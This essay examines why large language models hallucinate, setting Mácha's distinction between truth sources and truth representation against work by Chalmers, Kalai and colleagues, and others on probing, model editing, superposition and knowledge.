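# The truth source problem and the truth representation problem for large language models

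## The two problems and the background they need

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and produce new text in reply to a request. Much of what they produce is true, but they also make false statements, which tend to sound just as fluent and assured. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or made-up statement that a model presents as fact. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about the cause of hallucinations, particularly whether it lies in the material that models learn from or in the way they work inside.

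A 2025 case shows why the cause of a false answer is hard to determine. Users asked ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-5, whether there is a seahorse emoji. There has never been one. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that the chatbot alternated between yes and no, offered a string of horses, unicorns and sea creatures, and reached the right answer only at the end. Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly. Theia Vogel, an independent researcher quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggested two explanations. The model may have learned the mistake from the many people who wrongly remember a seahorse emoji and have written about it online, or it may have generalised from the many other sea animals in the standard emoji set.

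The fault lies in the source if the model learned the mistake from people. If the model instead made the mistake by generalising, it might have done so even if every sentence in its training text had been true, because nothing inside it distinguished true claims from merely plausible ones.

In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), the philosopher Jakub Mácha names each of these faults. The truth source problem is that no input to a model reliably marks which statements are true. Training text mixes truth with error. A user may be mistaken or trying to mislead. Search results come from pages that the user does not control, and the system prompt, the standing instructions from the company that runs the model, is often hidden. Even a collection in which ninety-nine sentences out of a hundred are true has the problem if nothing marks the false one.

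The truth representation problem is that a model may have no internal state that represents a proposition as true or false. Mácha asserts that current models lack such a state, but others dispute this. He introduced his terms in March 2026 and few people have adopted them, so most of the relevant evidence comes from researchers who use other terms.

### How a model turns text into an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the model's basic task is to compute a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", a trained model gives "be" a high probability. To write an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

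A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the same wherever that token appears. Each layer then updates the list using information from the surrounding tokens, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the numbers for "it" come to reflect the link with "class". The list computed at one layer for one token is called a hidden state. If a model represents anything as true, the obvious places to look are its hidden states and its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model does these calculations.

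Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text taken from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in total. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. The procedure measures only how well the model predicted the next token, regardless of whether the sentence was true. Very often the likeliest continuation is also the correct one, as with "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The pretrained model completes text well but cannot reliably follow instructions.

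Post-training shapes how the model answers. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, then on human rankings of its own replies, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. For many newer models, they also reward answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Accuracy does enter the training signal in post-training, but only as far as the people or programs checking the replies can recognise it.

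To find out what information a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number as their example. Researchers collect sentences with plainly singular or plural subjects, record the hidden states at one layer, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the unseen sentences means that the hidden states contain information about number, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes to match, for instance from a singular verb to a plural one. Others have applied probing to sentences labelled true and false, but the results remain in dispute. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identified three flawed assumptions in the existing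 methods.

### What a proposition is

A proposition is the content of a statement. "Berlin is the capital of Germany", "Germany's capital is Berlin" and their German translations all express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) lists several roles that philosophers give propositions: they are the primary bearers of truth and falsity, the things that people believe or doubt, and the meanings of sentences. Philosophers disagree about whether one kind of thing can fill all of these roles, but the first is the one that matters for hallucination.

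The word "Berlin" is neither true nor false, because it names a city without claiming anything about it. Only a full sentence makes a claim that can be true or false. Its truth also depends on how the words are arranged, since "Jerry loves Paul" can be true while "Paul loves Jerry" is false, even though both contain the same words. Mácha's worry begins here, because on his account models represent meaning at the level of tokens, whereas truth belongs to sentences and propositions.

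He sets three conditions for saying that a model represents a proposition:

- The unit has a definite value: true, false, or some probability of being true.
- One can find that unit and change it independently.
- Training, design or an added store of knowledge ties it to a state of affairs that someone could verify, or to a good stand-in such as a curated database.

These requirements are demanding, and a model might meet only some of them. Probes mostly test whether hidden states carry anything like a truth value. Model editing, in which researchers change a trained model so that it gives a different answer about a chosen fact, tests whether that answer can change without affecting the model's answers about related facts.

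### Whether the two problems are independent

Mácha claims that one could solve either problem and still have the other. Four imaginary models make this claim easier to judge. Suppose someone asks each of them for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, though many people think it is Sydney.

Mácha's picture of the systems in use is roughly that of a model with an unreliable truth source and no representation of propositions. Asked for the capital of Australia, such a model will often answer "Canberra", because that answer is common in its training text. It will sometimes repeat the popular mistake instead, and on obscure matters it will produce falsehoods that nobody has written. Nothing inside the model distinguishes the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

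If the training text were accurate but the model's internals were unchanged, the text would not contain the claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia". But it would include the facts that Sydney is the country's largest city, and that Paris, London and Tokyo are both the largest cities and the capitals of their countries. The model could still combine these facts and wrongly conclude that Sydney is the capital. It would probably do well on facts that appear often in the text and make mistakes about those that appear rarely.

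A model that solves only the representation problem represents propositions but learns from unreliable text. It can distinguish the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital from the claim that Canberra is, and give the same answer however the user words the question. If its training text taught it that Sydney is the capital, it will say Sydney every time. Mácha calls such systems "models of language", able to express all possible facts without being right about which of them obtain.

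With both repairs, a system becomes what Mácha calls an adequate model of the world. It gives the right answer, and when it has no information on a question, it could in principle detect this and decline to answer. But it might represent Canberra as Australia's capital and still write "Sydney" to agree with a user who insists on it. Mácha comes close to granting this, since he calls representation a necessary step towards ending hallucination but does not claim that it would be enough.

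The claim that the two problems are independent mostly holds up conceptually, but Mácha's third condition conflicts with it. That condition ties a represented proposition to something verifiable. Read strictly, it includes part of the truth source in the definition of representation, so no model could have good representation and a bad source. The claim works better if representation means only the first two conditions.

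The two problems may be connected in practice, because training shapes a model's hidden states. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that post-training on human preferences selects internal states partly by how much they contribute to accurate answers, and that this selection gives those states the function of representing the world. If so, a better source of truth would help produce the representation, and researchers could not solve the two problems separately.

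Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. This supports Mácha's point that good data are not sufficient. But the proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on its predicting one word at a time, so it would also cover a model that did represent propositions. So an error after training on perfect data is not, by itself, evidence that a model fails to represent propositions.

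The difference between the two problems shows up in the errors. Some hallucinations repeat what is in the training data. Mácha's examples are the outdated statement that Pluto is the ninth planet and the myth that humans use ten percent of their brains. He reserves the word confabulation for hallucinations that do not repeat anything in the training data, and he attributes these to the truth representation problem alone. Kalai and colleagues give what looks like a clear case, because copying does not explain well why the wrong answers vary so much. They asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007 and three different universities. No model had the right title or year. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

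Most cases are less clear. The seahorse could be a copy, a generalisation or both, and nobody can tell which without searching the training data. Mácha concedes that it is hard to show empirically that hallucinations usually go beyond the data, and he does not insist that confabulations outnumber copied errors.

### What it can mean for a model to know something

Saying that a model "knows" the capital of Australia may mean only that it gave a true output, in this case by writing "Canberra" when asked. Much early research used this standard, counting a fact as known if a model could fill in the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Germany is ___", even by a lucky guess.

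Being reliably true is a stronger condition, because the model has to be right across occasions and wordings. One correct answer is weak evidence of that. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete the sentence above with "Berlin" and yet offer "Hamburg" for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Most users want reliability, but it is still less than knowledge, since a good encyclopedia is also reliable and nobody thinks the book knows anything.

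Knowledge in the philosophers' sense requires a knower. On the traditional account it is justified true belief: someone believes a true claim and has good grounds for it. Another tradition replaces the grounds with a reliable method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces this tradition to Frank Ramsey, who held, in a note published in 1931 after his death, that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. That comes close to reliably true output, but it still requires belief, so the model would need some state that functions as believing a proposition. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that models reliably pass on information whose grounds other people established, but have no reflective justification of their own. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska,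 2026) goes further and denies that models have beliefs, have justification or evaluate truth at all.

Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge, as an example from Fierro and colleagues shows. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. A strict definition requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the believer holds. By that definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers together imply that they are not. When they asked it to explain step by step, it gave sound reasons and mentioned that platypuses lack some typical features of mammals, so it does know by the standard of justified true belief. It also meets a looser, practical standard, because "mammals do not lay eggs"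 is nearly always right.

The same researchers surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Of the computer scientists, 52% agreed that true belief is enough for knowledge, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. Majorities of both groups (62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists) supported a definition on which knowledge must come from an effort aimed at truth, but how to test a model for such an aim is an open question. When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The survey dates from 2024, when models were much weaker, but better performance alone would not settle a disagreement that is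 partly about what "knowledge" means.

### Four views and five questions

Mácha considers representation the deeper problem. On this view, models hallucinate mainly because nothing in them stands for a proposition, and cleaner data will not change that. Some philosophers and researchers who study models' internals disagree, holding that trained models already represent propositions, at least partly and imperfectly. Other critics make the broader claim that predicting text has no relation to truth, so even a correct answer is only a plausible string that happens to be right. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to statistics and incentives, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn and most tests score a guess above "I don't know".

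Five questions divide these views, and experiments bear on all of them:

1. Can training extract truth from text that mixes truth and falsehood, when nothing marks which is which?
2. Can something other than text, such as human ratings or answers that a program checks, supply the missing truth?
3. Do hidden states separate true statements from false ones, or only statements that differ in some more superficial way?
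4. Can researchers find a single fact inside a model and change it without damaging others?
5. Do models use what they represent when they answer?

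## The view that representation is the deeper problem

In a 2025 conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that language models make things up for a systematic reason: "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". In his account, a model generalises from similarity and blends things that often occur together in its training text, so its output is always plausible but not always factual. *Language Without Propositions* opens with Pinker's remark and tries to turn it into a rigorous argument.

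### The argument

Mácha's reasoning has four steps:

1. A hallucination is a failure to produce a true statement.
2. To avoid such failures, a model must represent truth internally, so that truth and falsity can constrain what it writes.
3. Truth belongs to propositions, so a model that represents truth must represent propositions.
4. Current models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no internal unit for a proposition.

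If all four steps hold, models will keep hallucinating no matter how clean their training text becomes, and the truth representation problem is the deeper of the two.

The third step has support even from David Chalmers, who rejects the conclusion. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a hidden state that carries the concepts of Australia, capital and Sydney might belong to the claim that Sydney is the capital or to its denial. A cluster of concepts is neither true nor false. Chalmers thinks researchers could build on the concepts they find in models to find propositions there, while Mácha thinks a model has to start from propositions, but they agree that concepts alone are not enough.

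Mácha also argues by elimination, claiming that each of the usual explanations of hallucination either falls short or leads back to representation. One explanation is randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, so a temperature of zero should remove any errors that come from chance. In his view, it instead makes the model rigid and overconfident, and a little randomness usually gives better factual answers. Another explanation is softmax, the last calculation, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Softmax can exaggerate an error, but the error must have arisen earlier. He accepts a mathematical proof that every model must hallucinate on some inputs, but thinks it is too narrow to cover ordinary factual mistakes.

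Mácha treats weak reasoning, which seems a more serious candidate for the deeper problem, as a symptom of poor representation. He argues that a system can infer "The path will be wet" from "If it rains, the path will be wet" and "It is raining" only if it can take "It is raining" as true. He says much the same about post-training, which can teach a model to answer confidently when it is unsure, and can disrupt some facts while correcting others.

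Mácha's argument by elimination is incomplete because it does not address Kalai and colleagues' statistical argument that pretraining produces errors whether or not a model represents propositions. His replies to the other explanations also vary in strength. He is persuasive on softmax, since rescaling scores cannot explain where a bad score came from. But his reply about reasoning assumes part of what he wants to prove, because a model could represent "It is raining" well and still make mistakes in a long chain of inferences.

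### What the three conditions demand

The fourth step depends on Mácha's three conditions for representing a proposition: a truth value or probability, a unit that one can find and change on its own, and a connection to something that can be checked. Mácha defines propositions by their function, following a tradition that includes Gottlob Frege, the German logician who treated thoughts as the things that are true or false.

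The definition excludes several things that might look like propositions. An embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word, records how the word relates to other words, so it cannot be true or false. A knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form (Canberra, capital of, Australia), has entries with the form of propositions, but they are stored outside the model. A semantic frame, such as the general pattern of a buyer paying a seller, describes a type of event, whether or not any such event took place.

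A model might meet some of the three conditions and not others, so the claim that models "lack" propositions could mean that they fail all three or only one. The remedy would depend on which conditions they fail.

A strict version of the second condition would exclude people too, because nobody's beliefs are separately adjustable in that sense. Someone who learns that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, will also change their mind about where the country's parliament probably meets. Philosophers such as W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, whom Mácha discusses at length, held that the meaning of any single statement depends on a whole theory or language. Mácha allows for this by saying that independence should hold only between propositions that are independent in reality. On that reading, correcting the answer about Australia's capital may change the answer about its parliament, but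 not the answer about Russia's capital.

### Coherence, differences and grounding

Philosophers have long debated whether statements are true because they fit together (coherence) or because they match the facts (correspondence). Bertrand Russell objected to the coherence theory because a novel can be perfectly consistent and still false. Most philosophers now think that true statements must cohere but that coherence does not make them true. At first sight, language models look like the coherence theory put into practice, since they have plenty of text but no direct contact with the facts.

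Mácha thinks this description overstates what language models do. On his account, their output is coherent only in the sense that its tokens tend to occur together, not in the sense that its propositions can all be true together. The answers that Fierro and colleagues got about platypuses illustrate the difference, since each is a natural sequence of words but, strictly read, they cannot all be true.

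The distinction is clear, but it does not establish that models are limited to the weaker kind. A model reads and writes tokens, but its hidden states may represent more than individual tokens. The hidden state at the end of a sentence, for instance, can carry information about the whole sentence. Keeping track of what a text has already claimed can also help a model predict what comes next, since writers are consistent more often than they contradict themselves. The platypus answers show that this tracking is unreliable, but they do not show that it is absent.

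Mácha explains why models stop at tokens by drawing on the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words and not from a link to a thing. For example, French uses "mouton" for both the animal and the meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, so "sheep" and "mouton" do not have quite the same value. Following Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*, Mácha describes language models as the most radical realisation of this idea. A model learns how each token relates to all the others from patterns of use alone. That would explain why models write so well, and why their fluency does not guarantee that what they write is true.

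The obvious solution is to connect the words to the world. Computer scientists call the difficulty of doing so the symbol grounding problem. One answer is that training already makes the connection indirectly, because the name "Elon Musk" appears in the training text as a result of what the real man has done. Mácha finds such causal chains vague and easy to break, but his main objection would apply even if they were perfect. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false even if every word in it has the right meaning and reference. In fact, it is false only because its words refer to the right city and country. He concludes that the proposition itself must be grounded.

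Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) present a similar view in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, which describes mathematically how people and models each get from content to propositions that are true or false of the world. A person consults grounded content and interprets it, whereas someone using a model writes a prompt and interprets the output. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. Their analysis fits Mácha's picture, since the proposition arises when someone interprets the text. But the analysis does not examine hidden states, so it cannot settle whether something like a proposition was in the model before that interpretation.

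Mácha's objection to grounding words applies to propositions too, since a well-represented proposition can still be false. He accepts this, so he keeps the truth source problem separate from the truth representation problem.

### One vector for each atomic proposition

Mácha's proposed remedy revives logical atomism, an early twentieth-century programme that tried to break all factual claims down into basic ones. Russell took atomic propositions to be the simplest kind, such as the proposition that a particular thing has a particular quality. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, emphasised their independence instead: "From an atomic proposition no other can be inferred." Mácha prefers Wittgenstein's version because he objects that changing one fact in current models can alter others.

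He suggests giving each atomic proposition its own vector, which is a direction in the space of numbers that the model calculates with, and placing these vectors at right angles to one another. The model's confidence in a proposition can be pictured as the distance it has moved along that direction. Raising the value of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would not change the value of "Windhoek is the capital of Namibia", just as moving north does not take a traveller further east. The design would therefore guarantee that the second condition is met. More complex claims would be combinations of atomic ones.

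Mácha presents this as a research programme and says no working language model does it. He considers sparse autoencoders the closest existing technique. These are small networks that researchers train on a finished model to split its hidden states into many separate features. Chalmers describes one built for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Many of its units seem to match concepts, such as Rwanda or neuroscience. Some may match propositions, but Chalmers thinks it "out of the question" that every proposition has its own unit. He expects models to represent propositions by combining concepts, which Mácha wants to avoid.

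Wittgenstein himself gave up atomic propositions, and his reason applies to language models. A spot cannot be red all over and green all over at once, so "The spot is red" rules out "The spot is green". Neither sentence seems to break down into anything simpler, yet they are not independent. In a 1929 paper, he took this to mean that philosophers had not yet found the ultimate analysis of such sentences. Soon afterwards he stopped looking for that analysis and declared the idea of atomic propositions a mistake.

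Many of the facts that people ask models for rule out their alternatives. A country normally has one capital, a person has one date of birth and a dissertation has one title. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" excludes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" just as red excludes green. Vectors at right angles would not stop a model from giving both claims a high value, because they are meant to let each value change without affecting the others. They would not have prevented DeepSeek-V3 from giving three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, since each date would be a separate unit.

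Mácha responds that independence is an ideal for engineers and need not describe language accurately. Designers would choose facts that are reasonably self-contained, and a higher level of the system would handle the logical connections between them. This is a sensible design, but it gives up much of the remedy's appeal. The higher level would need to record which propositions exclude which, and Mácha objects to existing methods because they handle facts above the basic layer, where changes spread. The word "independent" has also changed its meaning. Two propositions are logically independent if the truth of one does not settle whether the other is true, whereas right angles guarantee only that one number can change without the other.

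### How many propositions would fit

The remedy is also limited because a space has room for only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, which is two for a flat sheet of paper and three for a room. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has hidden states of 12,288 numbers, so it has room for 12,288 such directions. Sixty-one facts about each of 200 countries would take up 12,200 of them.

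Even that count is generous, because the first condition requires a model to represent false propositions as false. Pairing each of 200 cities with each of 200 countries gives 40,000 claims of the form "this city is the capital of that country". That is more than three times as many as the space can hold, and they cover only one kind of fact. Mácha acknowledges that atomic propositions would far outnumber the roughly 50,000 tokens that models now handle. But those tokens already outnumber the dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that models commonly fit more than 50,000 tokens into a few thousand dimensions at most.

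They can do this because directions need not be exactly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose the overlap between two directions runs from 0, for a right angle, to 1, for the same direction. By a standard estimate, two randomly chosen directions in a space of m dimensions overlap by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−mε²/2). With m = 12,288 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −61.44. A set of N directions contains about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than 0.1 is below one as long as N is below e^30.72. The space therefore has room for more than twenty trillion directions with no pair overlapping by more than 0.1.

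This extra room brings interference, meaning that when one direction is active, every direction that overlaps with it looks slightly active as well. No arrangement avoids this completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical lower limit, the Welch bound. Among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) or more. For a million propositions in 12,288 dimensions, this limit is about 0.009.

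Whether an overlap of 0.009 is harmless depends on how many propositions are active at once. Suppose every pair overlaps by that amount and a model is reading the value of one proposition, whose full strength is 1. With 100 others active, their contributions mostly cancel if some are positive and some negative, leaving an error of around 0.09. If they all had the same sign, the error would be 0.9, nearly as large as the signal. If all million were active, the error would be around 9 even with partial cancellation, and the reading would be useless.

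So the space can hold a huge number of propositions as long as a model uses only a few at a time. This is a natural assumption, since a model answering a question about Australia's capital does not need the melting point of lead. Chalmers distinguishes a belief that a system holds all the time, which in a neural network would be in the weights, from a judgement that is active now, which would be in the hidden states. The limit of 12,288 applies to directions in the hidden states, not to the number of facts that a model's billions of weights can encode.

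How a model reads its hidden states also matters. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features that share one dimension. The first feature pushes a single number to +1, and the second pushes it to −1. A reader that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features perfectly, except when both are active, because the number is then 0, the same as when neither is. A linear reader, which can only rescale the number and add a constant, never recovers more than half of the variation in either feature. For larger spaces, they report that a single linear reader needs a width that grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once. A method that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the hidden state can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number, provided the directions are suitably arranged.

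These results make the remedy more feasible. Nearly orthogonal vectors could come close to satisfying the second condition, because changing one proposition would shift the others only slightly, and a threshold could remove those small shifts. Mácha would accept "slightly interdependent units" if they allowed a model to express more. But the remedy is also less distinctive, because existing models already use nearly orthogonal directions. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models and found strong superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. If nearly orthogonal directions are acceptable for propositions, the present architecture may not need replacing.

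Training seems to favour overlap because it lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active together, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposing pairs. At 90% it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. In the larger toy models that Liu and colleagues built on this design, networks with little overlap represented only the most frequent features and made larger errors than networks of the same width with more overlap. These features were artificial and not propositions, so the comparison with language models is loose. Still, a language model that kept facts at exact right angles would have to leave out most of them, presumably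 the rare ones, which models already tend to get wrong.

### Problems with the steps

The diagnosis could be right even if the remedy fails, so the four steps need testing separately. The second is that avoiding falsehood requires representing truth. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, and it represents nothing. A pocket calculator is more useful and almost never wrong about sums, although no part of it stands for truth. Mácha could fairly reply that neither can discuss history or medicine, and that a system that can needs some internal way of telling true claims from false ones. This is plausible, but it makes the second step a claim about what works in practice, which needs evidence.

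Some of the evidence in *Language Without Propositions* points away from this view. Mácha reports that researchers have greatly improved accuracy by splitting a model's output into atomic claims, checking each one against a source and keeping those that pass. The propositions here are outside the model. He also cites work by Chekalina and colleagues, who reduced hallucinations by giving models embeddings from a knowledge graph, and he takes this as a sign that models lack propositional structure. But the facts in a knowledge graph have also been checked by someone, so the improvement might come from the better source rather than the propositional form.

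Dawkins asked Pinker why a model could not just look things up in Google, and Pinker answered that hybrid models now do. Mácha concludes that these hybrids do not solve the representation problem and are therefore ineffective against hallucination. They may leave the representation problem unsolved, but it does not follow that they are ineffective, since Mácha himself describes gains from external checking.

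Mácha says that representing truth is necessary for avoiding hallucination, and also that its absence is the primary cause. The second claim does not follow from the first, because something can be necessary for preventing a problem without its absence being the main cause. Kalai and colleagues offer another candidate for the cause, namely facts that follow no pattern a model could learn. Moreover, if models have no propositions at all, they lack them both when they correctly answer "Canberra" and when they wrongly answer "Sydney", so this lack cannot explain the difference. The explanation must include something that varies, such as how often a fact appears in the training text.

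The fourth step is weaker than it first appears, because Mácha qualifies it. He writes that atomic propositions "are indeed represented in the basic layer", each distributed over a vast number of vectors. If so, Pinker's remark that nothing in a model corresponds to a proposition is false if taken literally. A more defensible objection is that models represent propositions in a form that does not let anyone address or change them separately, and so fail the second condition. This does not show that a distributed format causes hallucinations, since a distributed representation could in principle be accurate.

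Mácha's account of where propositions come from contains a factual error. Discussing Chalmers, he says that facts sit in a "middle layer" created by post-training and model editing, as though developers had added them to a system that previously contained only word meanings. Chalmers actually says that certain activations in a certain middle layer turned out to matter most for recalling a fact, a finding he takes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Meng and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which had been through pretraining only. They disrupted the models' processing of a subject such as "The Space Needle" and then restored individual hidden states to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". The important states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. "Middle" describes a position in the stack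 of layers, and these layers had learned the facts by predicting text. Meng and colleagues edited the models afterwards to test the finding.

Later work by Du, Li and colleagues (2025), *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, supports this by comparing models before and after post-training. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the places that mattered for judging a fact were almost the same in both versions, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Facts nearly always carried over when the researchers copied hidden states from the pretrained model into the post-trained one, but copying in the opposite direction often failed, so post-training had added some new ways of representing facts. Mácha is therefore right that post-training changes how models represent facts, but it does not create those representations from nothing.

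Correcting the mistake removes one of his reasons for thinking that facts are foreign to language models, but the complaint about format still stands. Meng and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for it. They report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. The two sentences express the same proposition, so a model that represented it as one unit would need only one edit.

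## The view that models already represent propositions

The Space Needle needed two edits, which suggests that models store facts in an awkward form. Chalmers discusses similar editing experiments and is more hopeful. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. If the model had only learned to finish one sentence differently, its travel advice should not have changed. Chalmers admits that the edited fact is fragile, because the model does not name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called". He still thinks the model represents the proposition, and he wants tools for reading that representation.

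### Attitudes and how to read them

Someone can believe that it will rain today, want it to rain, or think there is a one in four chance of rain. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each relates a person to the same proposition in a different way. If a machine represents the proposition that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, it matters a great deal whether the proposition serves as a description or as a goal.

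Chalmers extends the idea to generalized propositional attitudes, which a system can have without having a mind. This lets him avoid the dispute over whether language models have minds. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. The contents of these attitudes need not resemble sentences either, since a mouse's inner map of a place can be accurate or inaccurate. But this standard is easy to meet, and a thermostat arguably meets even Mácha's three conditions for the one proposition it deals with. For hallucination, the important question is whether a language model does anything similar for the millions of propositions that people ask it about.

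Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and a list of active concepts, such as "kill" and "humans", does not show which proposition the model represents. Some of the features they find are not even concepts. One becomes active when a model flatters the user, but it is possible to flatter someone without thinking about flattery. To identify propositions, researchers need to find out how a model combines concepts.

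Chalmers describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues that does this on a small scale. One probe identified people's names in a model's hidden states, and another identified countries. A third matched names to countries, using the fact that vectors that belong together share values in one part of the space. Together, the probes produced a list of propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. A format like this would ease the capacity problem with Mácha's remedy. A model could represent the 40,000 possible claims about 200 cities and 200 countries with only 400 concepts and a way of binding them, instead of a separate unit for each claim.

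The long-term goal is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes one proposition, p, is also committed to endless others of the form "p or q". A useful log would record only the active or important attitudes.

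Existing methods all fall far short of this. The usual probes have to be trained on known answers, and each proposition needs its own probe. Sparse autoencoders can find things that nobody was looking for, but these are mainly concepts rather than propositions. The reasoning that many models write out before answering is already in sentences, but it is often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer, and it leaves much out. Chalmers expects the work to take decades, so the claim that models have propositional attitudes rests for now on a few well-studied cases.

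### Whether training rewards truth

One objection to this view is that models do not value truth, because developers trained them only to predict the next word. Chalmers replies that post-training usually rewards true answers, and that the best possible prediction of text may require mostly true beliefs about the world. He adds that both kinds of reward leave plenty of room for error.

In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha argues against the second reply. He says that if the "best" prediction is the statistically most likely one, making it requires no beliefs about the world. If "best" means truest, he argues, this conflicts with how models learn, because some true claims are rarer in text than the false ones they contradict.

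The objector is right that predicting text can conflict with stating the truth. A good predictor should expect a careless magazine article to repeat the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, and a neurology textbook to deny it. Keeping track of the claim itself and of who tends to make it would help a model predict both. To do this, the model would have to represent the proposition, but it wouldn't have to believe it. So the objection concerns the truth source problem and doesn't show that models fail to represent propositions.

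The other half of Mácha's argument is that producing likely text requires no beliefs. This comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model can do nothing except predict tokens because pretraining rewarded it for doing so. A training objective explains what shaped a system, but it doesn't fully describe what the system does afterwards. Researchers have to look inside trained models to find out whether prediction has produced representations of the world.

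### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) is the fullest attempt to use such findings. They take five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. They look for internal states with truth conditions, meaning states that represent the world correctly if it is one way and incorrectly if it is another.

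Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The first condition is that the model's internal states carry information about the world, which here is the board. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from those states, with an error rate of 1.7%.

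That result alone could be misleading, because the states might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to compute the board from that list. The second condition is therefore that the states cause the model's behaviour. When researchers altered the state for a chosen square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which showed that the model was using the information.

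The third condition is that representations guide behaviour in something like the way ordinary reasoning does. An Othello game can begin with any of four moves. When the researchers left all games that began with one particular move out of the training data, the model did equally well in those games, so it had not just memorised positions. However, a later analysis suggested that the model chooses moves by thousands of narrow rules of thumb. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this makes its behaviour look less like reasoning.

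The fourth condition is that the structure of the representations mirrors the structure of what they represent. For example, GPT-3 was trained only on text, but when given a few red shades paired with numerical colour codes, it could predict the codes for blues. The fifth condition is a history of selection. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism survive. Unlike natural selection, training does not depend on random mutations, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant because both processes give a system something it is supposed to do.

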